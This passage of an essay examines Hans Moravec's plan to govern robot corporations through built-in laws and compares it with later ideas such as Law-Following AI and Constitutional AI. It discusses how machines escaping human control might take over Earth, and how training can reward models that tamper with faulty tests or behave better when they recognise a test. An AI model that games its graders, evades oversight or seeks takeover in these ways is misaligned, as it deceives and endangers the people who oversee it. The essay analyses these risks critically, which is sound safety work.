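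Competition offers some protection, since a company has good reason to expose a rival that deceives its customers. But nearly all companies gain from lower taxes. Each could nudge voters toward them without speaking to the others, and antitrust rules against collusion wouldn't prevent this. The Futurist reported Moravec's own musing that robots might surpass us so far that we end up like pets. People in that position might live very comfortably, but they wouldn't set the rules they lived under.

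### A second set of rules

The writer Charles Platt challenged Moravec on the control plan in a 1995 Wired interview, part of which is in Elon University's database of predictions. Platt asked whether robots would exploit loopholes as businesses do, steal from one another and cheat on their taxes. Moravec answered by citing the police and antitrust clauses. Platt objected that Moravec needed these extra rules only because robots would break the original ones. He said the system still looked unstable, and Moravec agreed that it was.

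A second set of rules can still help, depending on why the first one failed. Suppose there are ten companies and each has a 1% chance of going rogue in a given year. If the failures are independent, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one company goes rogue, but only about one chance in five billion that six or more do, so a lawful majority can nearly always deal with the outlaws. If all ten instead share a flaw that has a 1% chance of showing up, they all go rogue at once when it does, and no lawful company is left to act.

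Moravec's plan makes shared flaws likely because every company has the same core law. A loophole that looks legal to one will look legal to the rest. In the fertiliser example, nine other companies examine the farm plan, find no offence and leave the polluter alone, and they may even copy the plan. Splitting up large companies doesn't help unless the new companies also think differently.

The same difficulty can arise inside a single machine. In a mailing-list post on Asimov's laws, Finlayson (1999) quoted Dan Fabulich's summary of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a programmer who writes an absolute law into an intelligent system must also write code to stop the system from changing the law, and then protect that code too. Moravec had a partial answer, since a company that didn't want to break the law would have little reason to delete it, but this only helps if the company's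 motives are right to begin with.

Moravec replied to Platt that everything would depend on how people created the machines. He called crafting them and their laws "the most important thing humanity ever does" and expected it to attract the best minds of the 21st century. Yet in his forecast, computers take over law and policy making along with the rest of office work. By the time robot companies ran the economy, the people who had written their laws would be retired, and voters would probably have to rely on machines to identify which laws needed fixing.

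## Where does the control break down?

Moravec's built-in laws work best while people can supervise robot companies, and he accepted that some companies would move beyond supervision. The taxes and competition that keep the companies useful on Earth also push their research into space, where machines tolerate the vacuum far better than living things. Moravec imagined a company launching a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where it would turn local material into a research division of almost any size. The division would send product designs home and receive market news in return.

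People can control the division through its parent company while that company survives. But if the parent fails, the division may carry on alone, becoming an Ex. In *Superhumanism*, Platt's Wired interview, Moravec described the result as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". An Ex rarely encounters the people and taxes its built-in laws cover, and those laws fade as it redesigns itself without voters to direct the changes.

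This fits badly with Moravec's claim that a lawful company would rather die than break the law. Such a company should also refuse any redesign that made it less lawful. Small errors might get past it, though. If each redesign preserved 99% of the law's influence, about 37% would remain after 100 redesigns and less than 1% after 500. The division could prevent this by checking every new version against the original laws instead of the previous version. But checking takes effort, and a neighbour that skipped it might grow faster.

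Bankruptcy law suggests a partial remedy. When a company on Earth fails, its creditors take over its factories. Voters could require every space division's core law to include, before launch, a duty to accept a new owner. This would deal with many orphaned divisions, but only while they still obeyed, since creditors can't easily seize a division on an asteroid by force.

### Leaving Earth and humanity

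People could become Exes too. Corporate law doesn't bind individuals, so a person who became an expandable robot would have a robot company's powers without its built-in laws. Moravec thought a ban would drive such conversions underground and lead to ugly confrontations when the authorities discovered them. Without restrictions, though, transformed people might trample the planet, perhaps by accident.

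As a compromise, Moravec would let people on Earth improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human, and with it the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money for a comfortable home in space and complete freedom from human law. Voters might even let people do both, by sending one copy of themselves into space and keeping another on Earth, modified to prefer staying.

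A legal way out makes secret conversion less tempting, but someone who wants both superhuman powers and a home on Earth still has a reason to convert secretly. The severance payment would also help fund beings that Earth might later have to defend itself against.

Moravec expected Exes to spread through the solar system and specialise. Some would hold territory near the sun or among the comets, and others would leave for the stars. Exes would settle most conflicts by compromise or merger, and he told Platt that war would be rare because a third party could eat the pieces. But an Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, and people who stayed too long on Earth before converting might be eaten too.

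Moravec still gave reasons to expect some law and decency to survive. Even a superintelligence can't foresee every effect of changing its own character, so it would have good reason to keep principles that had served it well. He suggested that an Ex might divide its mind into a detailed design that it changes often and a "constitution" of general principles that it almost never changes. Former companies would probably keep much of corporate law, and former humans would probably stay decent. Reputation would also help. People can manage about two hundred relationships, he wrote, but an Ex could remember its dealings with billions of others, so cheats would struggle to find partners.

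Reputation mostly protects those who have something to trade, and retired humans would have little to offer an Ex. It might protect them indirectly if weaker Exes judged how a strong Ex would treat them by how it treated humans. Moravec also expected constitutions to evolve, with the effective ones becoming more common, but a constitution can spread effectively even if it doesn't require Exes to leave Earth alone.

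In the interview, Moravec told Platt that the Exes would convert the matter around them into thinking machinery, expand towards Earth and eventually want to use the planet. He didn't think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

Moravec's proposed planetary defence, built on the police clauses, would have to cope with the Exes' faster growth. Suppose Earth's companies start a hundred times as powerful as the Exes and double their power every ten years, while the Exes double theirs every five. Earth's lead halves every decade and disappears after about 66 years.

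### A plan for human extinction?

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, considered Moravec's earlier book *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to Platt. He had also accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity". In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview published in English in 2023, Pörksen asked him to explain the comparison.

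Weizenbaum answered that he wasn't calling Moravec a Nazi. The Nazis had described Jews as vermin, which made mass murder easier by denying the victims' humanity. He feared that describing people as only information-processing machines would similarly make the end of humanity seem bearable. He didn't much care whether anyone could build the robots, because he thought the idea was already doing harm.

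The comparison is unfair to the universal pension, which would support everyone for life. But Weizenbaum identified a real weakness, because a planner who finds the end of humanity acceptable has little reason to close a loophole that leads there. Moravec described the space loophole in detail without trying very hard to close it. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, subtitled "On the project to make human beings extinct", also opens with a passage from *Mind Children* in which artificial progeny usurp the human race.

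In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage from *Robot* on how economic competition could drive humans extinct. Moravec compared this with South America, where nearly all the marsupials died out after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Joy called this "a textbook dystopia" and concluded that, in Moravec's view, humans clearly face extinction. Kulveit and colleagues later called the same danger absolute disempowerment.

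The passage is partly an argument for the pension. Moravec went on to say that governments could use taxes to support people in high style, "perhaps for a long while". Joy quoted those words too but wasn't reassured, and the Wired interview supports his reading of how Moravec expected things to end. Joy also worried about machines that copy themselves, because they can multiply a single mistake. Moravec's seed colonies would be machines of this kind.

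*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply to Joy, points out that he cited only Moravec on runaway AI, perhaps because "Moravec's view is the most frightening available". The complaint about Joy's choice of evidence is reasonable, but it doesn't close the loophole.

When Platt said that the machines would bring about our demise, Moravec replied, "But I don't consider it a demise". He saw robots as a continuation of humanity, so their takeover would be no more an extinction than children succeeding their parents. He thought they might even resurrect us by simulating our whole civilisation. If people refused to change, he argued, a comet, disease or unstable sun would kill them sooner or later. He thought people would choose each step towards this future by buying the next robot, so no one was forcing it on them.

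The family comparison leaves out that people on Earth would die because the machines wanted their planet, whereas parents die of old age whatever their children do. Buying a robot to clean the house isn't consent to being killed, and the takeover would also kill people who had never bought one. The promised resurrection helps only if a perfect copy of a person is that person, which many philosophers dispute.

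### Written motives and grown ones

Even before any company leaves Earth, the control plan needs people to be able to write a machine's motives. Moravec no longer thinks they can. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of his 2026 interview with New York magazine, says he had expected engineers to design the parts of an artificial mind that permit or forbid behaviour. But neural networks, the webs of adjustable connections behind today's AI models, learn from data, and people can't specify their every motive. He thought such limits wouldn't work very well, since AI systems already get around restrictions, and that we would have to make way for these systems regardless.

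Moravec's 1993 essay lists neural networks among the methods that second-generation robots would use to improve their skills. But he expected people to write the part that sets a machine's goals. His conditioning modules stay inside the machine, where an engineer can correct a single penalty, as in the fertiliser example.

Developers of current AI models score behaviour too, but mostly during training. A program adjusts the strengths of the network's connections so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The finished network has no list of penalties that an engineer can edit. To correct a fault, developers usually have to train the network further, then test whether the correction holds in situations the training didn't include.

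Training can also reinforce a motive that nobody intended. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 programming tasks, and on 990 of them only proper work earns a good grade. On the other 10, the grader is faulty, so honest work fails and tampering with the test succeeds. A model that cares about the work gets 990 good grades, while one that cares only about grades gets all 1,000. Training therefore favours the second model, although the two behave identically on 99% of the tasks.

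Even a low rate of cheating would matter in a company that acts constantly. If an AI agent cheats in 1% of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, it has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At a 4% rate, the chance is 98%.

Developers can test how often an agent cheats, but a single percentage combines harmless shortcuts with serious fraud. It also excludes any cheating that testers miss, and a model may behave better if it recognises a test.

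Test tasks also can't reproduce an economy in which companies operate for decades, trade with one another and redesign themselves. A cheating rate doesn't show whether lawful companies would act against an outlaw, as the police clauses require, or join it.

### Later plans for lawful machines

Robin Hanson, who had debated Moravec in 1998, argued in the blog post *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should care more about whether robots keep the law than whether they share human values. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they most need a country that respects their property.

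Like Moravec, Hanson hopes for a comfortable human retirement protected by law, but his proposal doesn't depend on a pension or on people writing the machines' motives. Robots would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and humans would live off their own property under the same law. A robot that took human property would threaten the rules that protected its own property. This is a better answer to the problem of distance than Moravec's, because robots in space would also have to get along with one another.

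But robots could agree on rules that protect one another and exclude humans, much as colonial powers often respected their own citizens' property while taking land from indigenous peoples. Humans would also have to own enough to begin with. If the price of land and energy rose faster than their savings, robots could price them out without breaking any law, as in the passage Joy quoted.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose something closer to Moravec's original design. They want AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, to be loyal to the people they serve but refuse illegal orders. Like Moravec, they would start from a broad body of existing law, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They would also place legal duties directly on AI agents, which they compare to the invention of corporate personhood.

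They don't expect programmers to translate all this law into code, because current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. A model could apply a law to a situation its developers hadn't considered. Agents that refused illegal orders would also replace one of the checks that Kulveit and colleagues feared losing when machines take over from soldiers and police.

But a model can understand a law without having a motive to obey it, and one that reads statutes well can also find the gaps in them. So the proposal still faces both the loophole problem and the problem of grown motives. It also doesn't protect people from bad laws. If a government lawfully abolished the universal pension, law-following agents would help carry out the decision.

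AI developers have already applied a related idea by training models on written constitutions. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and developers train it on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. Those choices help determine the scores used in further training.

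An AI constitution resembles internalised law in that people write down principles and try to make them part of what the machine wants. But Moravec's laws would stay in the machine as a component that people could adjust, whereas a constitution affects the network only through training. Another difference is that a private company writes the constitution, while Moravec wanted voters to direct the laws.

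Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies mostly on explained values and judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. In it, Anthropic also asks the model not to undermine human oversight, so that people can correct the model if training has gone wrong. This is a sensible precaution, but the model learns to accept correction through the same imperfect training as everything else. If models train their successors, small departures from the constitution could build up over the generations unless people keep checking each new model against the original document. Moravec expected the laws of an abandoned space division to fade in much the same way.
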